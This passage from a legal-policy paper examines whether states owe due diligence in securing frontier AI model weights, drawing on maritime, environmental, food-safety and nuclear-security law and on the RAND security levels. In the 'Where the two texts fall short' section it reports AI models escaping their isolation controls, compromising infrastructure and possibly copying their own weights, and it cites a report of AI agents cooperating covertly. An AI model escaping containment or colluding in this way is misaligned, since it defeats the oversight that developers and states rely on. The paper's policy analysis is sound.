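Neither *Tehran Hostages* nor *Bosnian Genocide* settles the question, because in both cases the state had means that it failed to use. Paragraph 431 of *Bosnian Genocide* still suggests an answer, because it requires a state to use its means as far as circumstances permit once it knows or should know of a serious risk. State A cannot require a finished SL5 facility in 2026, but it can pay for a feasibility study, start a pilot site and press chip manufacturers for better protection. If it does none of these things, it has already failed to use its available means, even if the consequences appear only in 2030.

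Other law supports this view. The *Alabama* arbitrators refused to accept Britain's own weak legislation as an excuse. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state cannot plead force majeure (an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes performance impossible) if its own conduct caused the situation. Applying the same idea to a state that has not built the necessary data centre would be a fairly small extension.

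The date of the theft would matter. Suppose an SL5 facility takes four years to build, and A should have recognised the need for one when RAND published its levels in 2024. A diligent government could then have had the facility in 2028. If thieves took the weights in 2027, A could fairly say that no reasonable effort would have produced SL5 in time. It would still have to answer for any measures it could have taken within weeks but did not. If the theft happened in 2030, that excuse should fail.

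A could dispute the starting date. RAND's experts disagreed about SL5 in 2024, so a government could reasonably have studied it before committing tens of billions of dollars. That argument was weaker by the end of 2026, because a detailed draft standard existed and Anthropic had acknowledged that no frontier developer could stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Even a government that still doubted SL5 would struggle to justify not having paid for a feasibility study.

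A would be in an even worse position if it had known that no adequate facility existed when it let the developer train the model. A could have made the developer wait, so the lack of one would not explain why the weights were at risk.

Some countries could never build an SL5 facility, however early they started. The Court's test accounts for this by considering what each state is able to do. But a country that cannot protect a dangerous model can still refuse to let a company store a copy there. It might lose some investment, but refusing requires very little technical skill.

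## How do outside technical standards become part of a state's duties?

If C brought a claim over a stolen model, the judges could hardly work out for themselves how a data centre should be secured, so they would have to assess A's rules against non-binding guidance. Judges and treaty drafters have faced the same problem with ships, paper mills, food and plutonium. In all four fields, technical documents with no legal force of their own now help determine whether a state has met its obligations.

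### Treaties that point to other rules

A rule of reference is a treaty clause that makes standards written elsewhere part of a state's duties. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, completed in 1982, contains many of them. It does not specify details such as which lights a ship must carry. Instead, article 94 requires a state to conform to "generally accepted international regulations, procedures and practices" when it regulates ships under its flag. Under article 211, its laws on pollution from those ships must "at least have the same effect" as generally accepted international rules and standards.

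Most of these rules come from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. Governments have drawn up more than 50 treaties through it since 1948, along with many codes and guidelines. Governments can therefore tighten the rules for ships without renegotiating the Convention.

The South China Sea arbitration of 2016 shows how the clause works. In April and May 2012, Chinese government ships approached Philippine vessels at high speed near Scarborough Shoal and tried to cross closely in front of them. The arbitrators found that this broke the IMO's collision regulations, which require a safe speed and early action to keep clear. They held that article 94 incorporates those regulations into the Convention, so China had broken the Convention too. China had also accepted the regulations separately, so the arbitrators did not have to decide whether the clause could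 bind a state that hadn't.

That question depends on what "generally accepted" requires. In a written statement for the Tribunal's climate case, IMO said there are no definite criteria. It suggested looking at how many states have joined a treaty and what share of the world's shipping tonnage they register, because tonnage roughly indicates how widely ships will follow the rules. It also noted that 175 member states take part in its work.

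The phrase must require less than the consent of each state. If a rule bound only the states that had ratified it, the clause would add nothing to their existing duties. The phrase probably requires more than a majority vote at one meeting, since a rule that most of the industry ignores is hardly accepted.

The IMO's law institute in Malta notes that although the Convention clearly obliges its parties to apply IMO rules, these are very precise technical provisions that would normally bind only states that had joined the treaties containing them (IMLI, 2020). By 1982 governments had already adopted the main IMO treaties on safety, pollution and crew training, and nobody disputed that some of them were generally accepted, so a state that joined the Convention then knew roughly what it was taking on.

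In its 2024 climate opinion, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied article 211 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to greenhouse gases from ships, which few of the convention's negotiators can have had in mind. Flag states' laws on these emissions must now have at least the same effect as the generally accepted rules, even those adopted after the convention.

A treaty on AI security could do the same in a single sentence by requiring states to protect weights at least as well as generally accepted standards require. The nearest equivalent of tonnage would be the computing power each state hosts. By that measure, the United States and China could make a standard generally accepted almost by themselves, and no standard could become generally accepted without them. Neither would have to join the treaty, however. The United States belongs to the IMO but has never become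 a party to the Convention.

### A European document and a Uruguayan mill

Judges can also use a document as evidence even if no treaty mentions it. In Pulp Mills, Argentina complained that the mill at Fray Bentos did not use best available techniques, meaning the most effective methods that are technically and economically feasible in the industry. Argentina wanted a third round of wastewater treatment and an empty basin to catch spills. Uruguay replied that a third round would use much more energy and produce more carbon emissions and sludge.

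In paragraph 223, the International Court of Justice held that due diligence under the river treaty included carefully considering the technology a plant would use. It then referred to the European Commission's December 2001 reference document on best available techniques for pulp and paper. In paragraph 225, it found no evidence that the mill fell short of those techniques in its discharges per tonne of pulp.

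Neither country belongs to the European Union, so the document did not legally bind them, but both had called it the industry standard. It covered this kind of mill in enough detail for the Court to compare it with measurements. Uruguay's permit of February 2005 also required the mill to use the techniques in the document (paragraph 246), so to that extent the Court was judging Uruguay by a standard that Uruguay itself had chosen.

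Argentina had less success with the UN Environment Programme's guidelines on impact assessment. The river treaty required both countries to keep their rules in line with the recommendations of international technical bodies, so the Court accepted that Uruguay had to take the guidelines into account. But the guidelines required only that an assessment's detail match the project's likely effects, and listed no minimum contents. In paragraph 205 the Court left the contents to each state. The UN guidelines were much more representative of the world's governments than a European industry document, but they were too vague to judge an assessment by.

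Even a precise recommendation has limited force under such a clause. *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law* (McIntyre, 2011) quotes the Court's explanation that national rules must comply with binding agreements but need only be compatible with technical guidelines. The Court also rejected Argentina's argument that the clause made the parties' other environmental treaties part of this one.

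Where no shared standard existed, the Court used Uruguay's own law. Neither the river commission nor Argentina had set a limit for phosphorus, but Uruguay allowed up to 5 milligrams per litre in discharges. The mill's discharges averaged 0.59 in 2008. Judging a state by its own rules could reward it for setting weak ones. The river treaty reduced this risk by forbidding either country to lower its existing technical requirements, and a treaty on model weights could include the same rule.

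The Court was also lenient about a single bad reading. On 9 January 2008, the mill's discharge of chlorinated compounds reached 13 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 6. The Court said in paragraph 228 that it could not find a breach without convincing evidence of a more lasting problem. This makes sense for a river, because it can usually dilute one day's excess. But a developer that leaves its weights exposed for one day may lose them permanently, so a court should be much less willing to excuse a serious lapse because it happened only once.

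### Newer standards and older duties

A later standard can raise a duty that already exists. The Seabed Chamber of ITLOS read the International Seabed Authority's older nodules rules in light of its newer sulphides rules, and inferred from the newer rules that states had come to accept "best environmental practices" as part of due diligence itself (paragraphs 136 and 137). Nauru's company was looking for nodules, so Nauru would have had to require the company to follow those practices even before the Authority amended the nodules rules in 2013.

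The Chamber's inference was fairly safe because the same states had adopted both sets of rules through the same organisation. If several governments agreed on general duties for weight security in 2027 and on detailed requirements for one class of model in 2029, a court could read the first agreement in light of the second. A private standard would be much weaker evidence that governments had become convinced such requirements were needed.

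States can also make a recommendation binding by referring to it in later rules, as the Authority's regulations did with the Rio Declaration's statement on precaution. The International Court of Justice went further in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which included relevant international rules and standards among the factors that determine what due diligence requires (para. 287). The Court said current standards "may arise from binding and non-binding norms", and that states may find them in decisions of treaty conferences and "in recommended technical norms and practices, as appropriate".

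This is probably the best authority for using an outside standard to judge how a state protects weights, because the Court was explaining the customary duty to prevent environmental harm and did not rely on a clause like the one in the river treaty. However, the Court only required states to take current standards into consideration, so a state could depart from them for a good reason. The words "as appropriate" also leave a later court to decide which recommendations count.

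In the preceding paragraph of the opinion, the Court says it expects states to use readily available technology that can address a risk, but adds that cost may be a crucial factor, depending on a state's capabilities. A recommendation that two people approve any copying of weights would therefore count for more than one that requires a chip not yet on the market.

The same opinion shows how such texts can limit a government's discretion. The Paris Agreement lets each country set its own climate target. The Court read this together with a 2023 decision in which the parties recognised that the world needed to cut emissions by 43 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030. It concluded that countries must aim for targets that together can limit warming to 1.5°C. The parties had adopted the decision themselves, so they could not easily dismiss it as an outside view.

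### Food standards and trade

Trade law gives outside standards effect through a presumption. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies founded in the early 1960s, writes food standards, such as the maximum pesticide residue allowed on fruit. Governments are free to ignore these standards. But since 1995, the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement) has treated them as the international standards for food safety.

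Under article 3.1, members must base their measures on international standards where these exist. Under article 3.2, a measure that conforms to such a standard is presumed to comply with the agreement. A country that sets its residue limit at the Codex level can therefore expect to defeat a complaint from an exporter. If it sets a lower limit, article 3.3 requires a scientific justification or a proper risk assessment.

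The leading case concerned Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. Codex had standards for five of the six hormones in dispute, and the United States and Canada complained that the ban was stricter than the science supported. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the European Communities because the ban did not rest on an adequate risk assessment. But it rejected the lower panel's view that a measure "based on" a standard must conform to it, which would have turned Codex recommendations into binding rules. It also held that departing from Codex did not by itself put the burden of proof on Europe.

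Article 3.2 protects a state accused of regulating too strictly, but C complains that A regulated too loosely, so C would need the opposite presumption. Suppose A required foreign cloud companies to meet a recognised security standard before they could store its developers' weights. A presumption like Article 3.2's would help A answer the charge that it was protecting its own cloud companies from competition. It would give a court little help in deciding whether the standard was high enough to protect C's hospitals.

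### Graded protection for nuclear material

Nuclear security is the closest comparison, because it also deals with the theft of something dangerous that a private operator may hold. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes recommendations on physical protection as INFCIRC/225, which first appeared under that name in 1975 and had its fifth revision in 2011. It sorts nuclear material into categories by how useful the material would be for making a bomb. The table gives the main thresholds for material that has not been in a reactor.

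| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 0.5 kg but less than 2 kg | More than 0.015 kg, up to 0.5 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg but less than 5 kg | More than 0.015 kg, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg but less than 10 kg |
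| Uranium-235, enriched above the natural level but below 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

An operator must keep Category III material in an area with limited access, Category II material inside a protected area with barriers and alarms, and Category I material in an inner area inside that one, with tighter controls. Because the thresholds are set by mass, an inspector can determine the category with a scale and a laboratory test.

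The categories reflect how attractive the material is, but not how capable a thief to expect. Governments therefore also use a design basis threat, which describes the attackers, both employees and outsiders, whose attempts at theft or sabotage the protection must withstand. The government bases this description on intelligence about real adversaries, including their numbers, weapons, tools and knowledge. The operator then designs its protection against those attackers, and the regulator tests it.

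Suppose the threat is six armed attackers with explosives and help from one employee. The operator has to work out when its alarms would detect them, how long its walls and doors would delay them, and how soon armed guards would arrive. If the barriers hold for eight minutes after the alarm and the guards take ten to arrive, the site's defense fails even if each barrier is good on its own.

RAND's classes of attack operation serve a similar purpose for model weights, but in nuclear security the government chooses which threats an operator must protect against. The government also has to deal with attackers too strong for the operator. Under American regulations, a reactor operator need not protect against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else.

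A could not simply copy that division of work, because the company has to build much of the defence for model weights even when the attacker is a state. An army that attacks a reactor has to cross a border, and the state's own forces can try to stop it. A foreign intelligence service that steals weights may enter through an employee's laptop and leave through the company's network, so the government can't intercept it in the same way.

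#### From recommendation to obligation

INFCIRC/225 is not binding by itself. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, made similar thresholds for categorizing material binding, though its protection requirements covered mainly international transport. A 2005 amendment, which entered into force in May 2016, extended the treaty to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use and storage.

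The amended convention sets out twelve fundamental principles, which its parties must apply as far as is "reasonable and practicable". One requires a graded approach, and another requires a state to base protection on its current evaluation of the threat. The IAEA's detailed recommendations are in a separate document, INFCIRC/225, which explains how to put these principles into practice. A party may choose other methods, but if it ignored the recommendations and put nothing comparable in their place, it would struggle to show that it had applied the principles.

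Supply agreements can impose the recommendations more directly. When American regulators review a proposed export of nuclear material, they check whether the receiving country's protection is comparable to what INFCIRC/225 recommends. A country that wants the material therefore has to accept recommendations it could otherwise decline. Countries that control advanced AI chips could similarly make chip sales conditional on weight security.

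National law then binds the operator. A regulator can write the measures into a licence, inspect the site and withdraw the licence if the operator fails to comply. Similarly, Uruguay put the European techniques into the mill's permit.

### What made these documents usable

States helped write or adopt most of the documents that courts and treaties have relied on. Governments negotiate IMO rules, vote on Codex standards and send experts to help revise the IAEA's recommendations. The European document on pulp mills is the exception. Neither Argentina nor Uruguay had any say in it, but their later acceptance made up for this. RAND is a private institute, so its security levels would probably have to depend on similar acceptance by states.

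Agreement among experts also matters, because judges cannot settle engineering disputes themselves. The European Commission draws up its reference documents through working groups that include national officials, industry and environmental organisations. If people with such different interests agree that a technique works and is affordable, a state that rejects it needs a good explanation. A document that records only one group's view would be much weaker evidence.

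Precision seems to be the hardest condition to do without. Later acceptance can replace participation, and a court can hear other experts if a document had too few authors. But a court cannot measure conduct against a text whose only instruction to states is to do what is appropriate. Too much precision is also a problem, because a list of exact measures becomes outdated faster than a general principle.

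The procedure for updating a standard therefore matters. Under the IMO's treaty on pollution from ships, technical amendments can take effect by tacit acceptance, which means they enter into force after a set period unless a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. The acceptance period can be as short as ten months, which is quick for a treaty, but a developer may release several models in that time. The IAEA took twelve years to move from the fourth to the fifth revision of INFCIRC/225. A weight-security standard would need a faster process, perhaps with fixed duties in a treaty and a technical annex that experts review every few months.

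### Did the state ever agree?

International law normally binds states through their consent, and each of these routes relies on a looser form of consent. A state that joins a treaty with a rule of reference accepts standards it has not seen and may later oppose. Tacit acceptance treats silence as agreement, which disadvantages governments with too few specialists to read every amendment. Counting tonnage gives extra influence to countries with large ship registries, and counting computing power would do the same for countries that host frontier developers.

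Voting creates a more serious problem, because a standard can then be used against governments that opposed it. Codex adopted its hormone standards in July 1995 by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. European governments had opposed them, and the United States and Canada soon relied on them in the WTO dispute. A 2002 case about labels on tinned sardines was brought under a different WTO agreement. The Appellate Body held that an international standard could count under that agreement even if the body that wrote it had not adopted it by consensus.

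Using advice as a legal benchmark can also make the advice worse. Before 1995, a government could let an ambitious Codex standard pass and then ignore it. Once standards affected trade disputes, governments had much more reason to fight over the wording. Security experts might likewise be less frank about what good protection requires if they expected a court to hold their own governments to that advice.

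Security standards are harder for other states to check than most food and shipping standards because parts of them are secret. A government cannot publish the details of its design basis threat without helping attackers, and the amended nuclear convention includes confidentiality among its principles. C could read A's general rules on weights, but probably could not see whether A had told its developers to prepare for only a very weak threat. It would help if a small group of cleared experts from other countries could review the threat A chose, though few governments would welcome this.

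These objections are strongest against making an outside document automatically binding. They are weaker when a court uses the document as evidence, because A can still argue that it is wrong, that it does not suit A's circumstances, or that A has replaced the measures it recommends with equally good ones. A's duty would come from international law, and the document would only help the court judge how well A had met that duty. A government that had put no serious protection in place could not escape that judgment by showing that it had never agreed to the document.

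## Could the published weight-security levels become the legal benchmark?

A court judging A's rules on model weights would want a document that was precise enough to apply, that experts broadly agreed on, and that was either written with states' help or later accepted by them. RAND's five levels and the draft SL5 standard of March 2026 come closest to meeting these conditions. The table shows how well each meets them.

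| Condition | RAND's levels | Draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Five researchers at RAND and one at a security company | A non-profit task force working with developers |
| Role of states | Officials gave advice, but not on behalf of governments | Government representatives gave advice |
| Agreement among experts | Good for SL1 and SL2, fair for SL3, poor above that | Open disputes over staff vetting, corrupted data and long-distance links |
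| Precision | Detailed lists of measures, but the outcome defines the level | Detailed controls, with some important choices left to the company |
| Outside verification | No agreed test | The company's own security officer approves its buildings |
| Updating | RAND expects corrections, but no standing body makes them | Further versions planned |

### Where the two texts fall short

The contributors to RAND's levels were well qualified, but they did not speak for governments. RAND thanks Anne Neuberger, then a White House official, and Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director. It adds that not all contributors support its conclusions and that they do not necessarily represent their institutions, including the US government. So C could not argue that help from one of A's officials meant A had accepted the levels.

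A state's later acceptance could make up for this. Google and Anthropic already use RAND's levels in their policies, but a company cannot accept a benchmark on behalf of its host state, A. State A could accept one itself by writing SL3 into a developer's licence, much as Uruguay wrote the European techniques into the mill's permit. It would then find it hard to object that a private American institute had invented the level.

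The expert scores behind the levels are less precise than they look. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the 38 attack methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on estimates they thought were wrong. It then published a rough, rounded average. Concentrating on suspect estimates is a sensible way to find mistakes, but few experts may have examined the estimates that nobody challenged.

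An inspector could check compliance with much of both texts. For example, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites, which is easy to check. But their draft also lets the company designate which models need SL5 protection, so a company could comply by designating none. A legal rule would have to let the regulator designate the models instead.

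The levels' biggest weakness as a legal benchmark is in rating a whole system. Assessors without internal access reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. Anthropic disputed the assessments, and no agreed test existed to settle who was right.

Both texts also need regular revision. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past their isolation controls during internal tests of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. A model that can do this might also copy its own weights. RAND defined its attacker classes by the people, time and money behind an operation, and those criteria don't fit a misbehaving model well. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider, but leave specific measures against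 it to later versions.

### Why a court might use the levels anyway

No alternative to the published weight-security levels is as developed. NIST's catalogue of security controls covers all kinds of information systems and does not specify which thieves a given set of controls would stop. Certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known international standard for information security, shows that an organisation manages its security properly, but the standard largely lets the organisation decide how much security it needs. Anthropic wrote its security levels for its own use.

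RAND's levels are also the common vocabulary. When Google recommends SL3 and a journalist reports that OpenAI falls short of it, both mean the same published definition. RAND intended this, because it wanted officials to be able to discuss security meaningfully with companies, "whether through regulation or voluntary commitments", and thought this required a shared understanding of how a company's measures translate into actual security.

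Defining a security level by the attackers it must stop also suits a duty of due diligence. As in nuclear security, a regulator could tell a developer which attackers to stop, such as a criminal syndicate. The developer could then choose different measures as technology changed, and a court could still ask whether the protection matched the danger.

A court may not need an exact benchmark. If A had no rules on weight security, the judges would not have to decide whether every item on the SL3 list was necessary. They could treat the list as evidence that experts had described practicable measures in 2024, none of which A had required. The list would be much less useful if A had required most of it and the parties disagreed about the rest.

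### What happened to SL3 in the European Code

The European Union came close to putting one of RAND's levels into an official text. Its AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet that duty. The Code's third draft, from March 2025, would have required signatories to meet at least SL3 or an equivalent.

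The final version, from July 2025, dropped the reference to RAND. Each signatory instead sets its own "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers its protection should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the signatory should expect given what its models can do.

Much of SL3 remains in the Code, because RAND designed that level to stop organised criminals and insiders. The Code also lists measures, such as encrypting the weights and keeping a register of where they are stored. A signatory that omits one must achieve the same objective another way.

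The Code's main omission is RAND's description of the attackers' staff, time and budget. Two developers could therefore both promise to stop criminals while planning for criminals with very different resources. The regulator could object to a weak goal, but would have to argue each case from scratch.

The vaguer wording is defensible. Citing SL3 would have given RAND, a private American institute, a good deal of influence over European law, and there was no agreed way to test for the level. The wording also leaves room for better measures than those RAND listed in 2024.

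Developers can still choose to use SL3. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical company might apply the Code, and requires SL3 before the company develops a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own. A model crosses that threshold if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The strongest closed models did considerably better than that in the British and American tests of July 2026, so by METR's threshold their developers should probably have had SL3 before training them. But METR stresses that the Code does not prescribe these thresholds and that the measures its draft attaches to them may not be sufficient.

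The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is publicly available for download. This exemption gives some official support to the view that A owes little care over weights that would add nothing to what is already public.

The Code has more authority than RAND's levels because the European Commission and a board of member states both judged it adequate. It therefore has the backing of 27 governments, although few frontier developers are based in those countries. A court could reasonably use both, citing the Code to show that governments expect protection against criminals and insiders, and RAND's work to decide what it takes to stop them.

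### American and British texts

The American and British governments have recommended many of the same measures as RAND but have not adopted its levels. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency, with British and other allied agencies, advised organisations that run AI systems to isolate the storage of weights and to strengthen the interfaces that give access to them. The 13 principles in Britain's voluntary code on the cybersecurity of AI, from January 2025, apply to AI systems in general, including simple chatbots, so they offer little guidance on stopping an intelligence agency.

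A national text can spread quickly. ETSI, a European standards body with members around the world, turned the British code into a technical specification within a few months.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, could give RAND's levels indirect legal effect. As METR notes, a large frontier developer has to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If developers came to agree that SL3 was a best practice, each of them would have to explain how it had addressed SL3, but the law would still not require any of them to meet it.

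Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a similar approach in a House draft, which would require developers to explain their cybersecurity for unpublished weights. Large developers would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed through NIST's AI centre, which would check them twice a year. Violations of the safety requirements could cost up to $1 million a day.

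The verifiers would need a common standard for weight security. If each developer wrote its own requirement, one verifier might approve SL2 and another insist on SL4 for similar models, and both could be doing their job. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, uses the term "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", so somebody would have to decide how secure the weights must be to meet that level.

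### A government hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an unsigned American policy paper, proposes that the government write its own scale. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

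Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, so assessors would no longer have to judge those companies from outside. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse.

A hazard level measures how dangerous a model is, whereas RAND's levels measure how well a company protects it. One of the paper's two precedents, the Energy Department's system, sorts nuclear facilities by how far the effects of an accident could reach, from the immediate area to beyond the site. The other, the biosafety levels of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes how a laboratory is built and how its staff work, while a separate system of risk groups classifies the microbes.

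A law on weights needs one scale for how dangerous models are and another for how well their weights are secured. RAND left the first open in 2024 because the assessment of large-scale risks from models was still a young field. A government hazard scale could therefore complete RAND's levels. The law could, for instance, require SL4 for any model in the second-highest hazard class. Without a hazard scale, a court would struggle to apply wording like that in IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of think-tank recommendations that calls for weight protection "commensurate with national security risks".

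The CDC's biosafety manual is an encouraging example. It is formally only guidance, but American funding bodies and the rules on the most dangerous pathogens rely on it, so a laboratory that ignores it may lose its grant or its permission to work with those pathogens.

Six months seems optimistic, however. The Energy Department can start from the amount of radioactive material in a building, but there is no comparable quantity for a model's ability to help with a weapon, and experts disagree about how to measure it. If the United States adopted the scale, C could hold the United States to it, but because the agencies would all be American, the scale would be much weaker evidence of what any other host state owed.

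### What adoption would take

Several states would need to take part in the body that issues the levels. An American defence document has become an international standard before. In 1983 the US Defense Department published criteria for grading the security of computer systems, known as the Orange Book. European governments and Canada wrote their own versions, and officials then merged all of these into the Common Criteria, which became an international standard in 1999. RAND's levels could follow the same route, but 16 years would be far too long.

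Some of the necessary cooperation exists. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) had an advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The panel gave only technical feedback, and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. A similar panel could estimate which attackers can use which methods, and governments could then decide what to require. Separating these tasks would also help keep the experts' advice frank.

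#### A test for a level

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that frontier AI development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is fairly clear for individual security measures, since an auditor can count the copies of the weights or try to access them without a second person's approval.

Testing the outcome is much harder. Suppose a level required a system to stop at least nine out of ten attacks of a certain class, and an inspector tested this by staging independent attacks. If 10 per cent of attacks succeeded, the chance of *n* failures in a row would be 0.9 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5 per cent when *n* is 29. The inspector would therefore need 29 failed attacks in a row to be reasonably confident that the system met the standard.

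Twenty-nine OC4 operations, at up to $10 million each, could cost $290 million. The quarterly exercises Nevo proposes would take more than seven years to reach 29, and the system would have changed many times by then. If all four attacks in a year failed, that would be good evidence only that such attacks succeed less than about half the time.

So before issuing a certificate, assessors would have to combine staged attacks with inspections and separate tests of the most important parts, such as the limit on outgoing data. They could also start an exercise halfway through by giving the attackers an employee's password and seeing how far they get. A successful attack would be more informative than a failed one, because it would show what to fix. Assessors already do something similar under the Common Criteria, where they consider how much time, expertise and equipment an attack on a product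 like a smart card would need.

#### Assessors and secrets

There are not yet enough qualified people to do this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that OpenAI's proposals for a federal framework depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not exist and will take years to develop. Finance offers a model. Since January 2025, EU law has required important financial firms to undergo staged attacks based on intelligence about real threats, generally at least every three years. The testers must meet set requirements for expertise.

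Assessors should also be independent of the people who write the standard. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote RAND's levels, was the only author from outside RAND. He worked at the security company Irregular, then called Pattern Labs. Irregular's staff would probably be among the best assessors available, but a company should not help write a legal standard and then certify its own customers under it.

Other governments would have to trust the results. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement generally recognise each other's certificates only at the lower assurance levels, which suggests that C would not accept A's word that a developer had reached SL4. Inspectors from a few countries could work together, but A would be showing them how to attack one of its most valuable companies.

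A company cannot publish a full assessment for the same reason. But governments can keep too much secret. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities without releasing it publicly. A secret framework may help a government manage its own risks, but another state cannot use it to judge whether that government has done enough. A workable division would be to publish the attacker classes, the main measures and the level each developer has reached, and keep the test scenarios and weaknesses confidential. RAND has already published its attacker classes and lists of measures.

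The issuing body would also need to schedule regular revisions, perhaps reviewing the measures every six months and the attacker classes every year. It could review them sooner after a serious incident, such as the escape of OpenAI's models.

SL1 to SL3 could go through this process first, because experts mostly agree on the measures and more assessors can test them. For now, SL4 could be a target, with deadlines for particular measures. The SL5 draft is useful for planning, but a court would be premature in treating version 0.1 as a legal standard, because it calls itself a preliminary draft and asks for evidence that might change it.

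### Would China accept such a scale?

A benchmark that left out China would miss one of the two countries that host most frontier developers. But China would object to the current texts, because RAND does a lot of work for the US Defense Department and the SL5 draft relies on rules from American intelligence agencies, including the NSA. China could not realistically ask the NSA to approve its encryption devices. American spies might also use published ratings to decide which Chinese developer to attack first, and American companies would have the same worry about Chinese spies.

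China is unlikely to object to the idea of levels, since it has had its own for years. Its Multi-Level Protection Scheme sorts information systems into five grades, and approved testers must regularly assess systems at grade 3 and above. But the grades depend on how much harm an attack would do to citizens, public order or national security. This makes them closer to a hazard scale than to RAND's levels, so a grade 3 system does not necessarily meet SL3.

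China has also joined the convention on protecting nuclear material and accepted its 2005 amendment. Under that treaty, each government assesses the threat for itself, so governments don't have to agree on whose spies or criminals are the most dangerous. In a similar agreement on weights, governments could agree on what it means to stop a criminal syndicate or a state agency, and each could write its own list of measures.

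Scientists could prepare such an agreement. The steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They took part as individuals, so their cooperation commits no government, but it shows the technical discussion is possible.

China may become more interested if it restricts open releases, because its developers will have more to protect. It might then accept common definitions but refuse foreign inspectors. C would have to rely on China's own account of its developers' security, but would at least know what China was claiming.

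If China rejected the levels altogether, a court could still use them against a host state that had accepted them, but it would have much less reason to use them against China. In Pulp Mills, both sides had called the European document the industry standard, whereas China would not have endorsed the levels in any comparable way.

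## Does meeting a standard prove that enough care was taken?

Suppose A writes SL3 into its law and assessors certify that a developer has reached it. Thieves copy the weights anyway, and the hospitals in C sue the developer. How much the certificate helps the developer depends on the legal effect of compliance.

Compliance may have no effect, because under strict liability a defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. ITLOS mentions treaties on nuclear energy and oil pollution that combine strict liability with a limit on the amount. In an ordinary negligence case, compliance is usually evidence of care, which a judge or jury weighs with the other evidence. A rebuttable presumption is stronger, because the court assumes that the defendant did enough until someone shows otherwise. Under a safe harbor, meeting a named standard excludes or limits liability, so a victim may lose even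 if the security was poor.

### Compliance as evidence

In September 2003 a fire at a nursing home in Nashville killed sixteen people. The building had no sprinklers, but no federal, state or local rule required them there, and only months earlier state inspectors had found that the home complied with the fire code. Thirty-two victims sued. According to *Providing a Safe Harbor for Those Who Play by the Rules* (Ausness, Barfield and colleagues, 2008), the company settled to avoid the uncertainty and expense of further litigation.

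The victims had a case because most American courts treat compliance with a safety rule only as evidence of care. This principle goes back to an 1892 railroad-crossing case, in which the US Supreme Court held that legislators and railroad commissioners could not decide in advance what ordinary care would require in every accident. The 1965 *Restatement* of tort law also allows a finding of negligence despite compliance "where a reasonable man would take additional precautions". New Mexico's model jury instruction, NMOneSource's *Ordinary care; evidence*, applies the same principle to both industry and government standards.

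Breaking a safety rule has a stronger legal effect than obeying it. Under the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who violates a safety statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute aims to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect the class of people that includes the victim. So if A's statute required SL3, a developer below SL3 would usually be negligent, but one that met SL3 might still be negligent. A's legislature would need to make clear that the statute protects people abroad, or the developer could argue that patients in C were not in the protected class.

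Ausness and colleagues consider the difference unfair to companies that follow the rules. They argue that regulators know more about safety than juries do, that modern regulations often reflect the state of the art rather than a minimum, and that inconsistent verdicts leave companies with no single standard to follow.

Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, gives a good reason for the difference. A regulator may have considered only some of the risks that a company has a duty to reduce. In the notation of Hand's formula, suppose that PL₁ is the expected loss from theft by criminals and insiders, and PL₂ the expected loss from theft by state agencies. If the regulator looked only at criminals and insiders, it required the precautions that PL₁ justified. The duty of care covers both risks, so it requires any precaution for which

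B < PL₁ + PL₂

If the regulator considered only criminals, a court can accept its conclusions and still find that the developer should have done more to guard against state agencies. But if the regulator also studied state agencies and rejected SL4 for good reasons, the court should normally defer, and compliance could then be a complete defence. A's regulator should therefore record which attackers it considered when it set the level.

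### The presumption in the EU's AI Act

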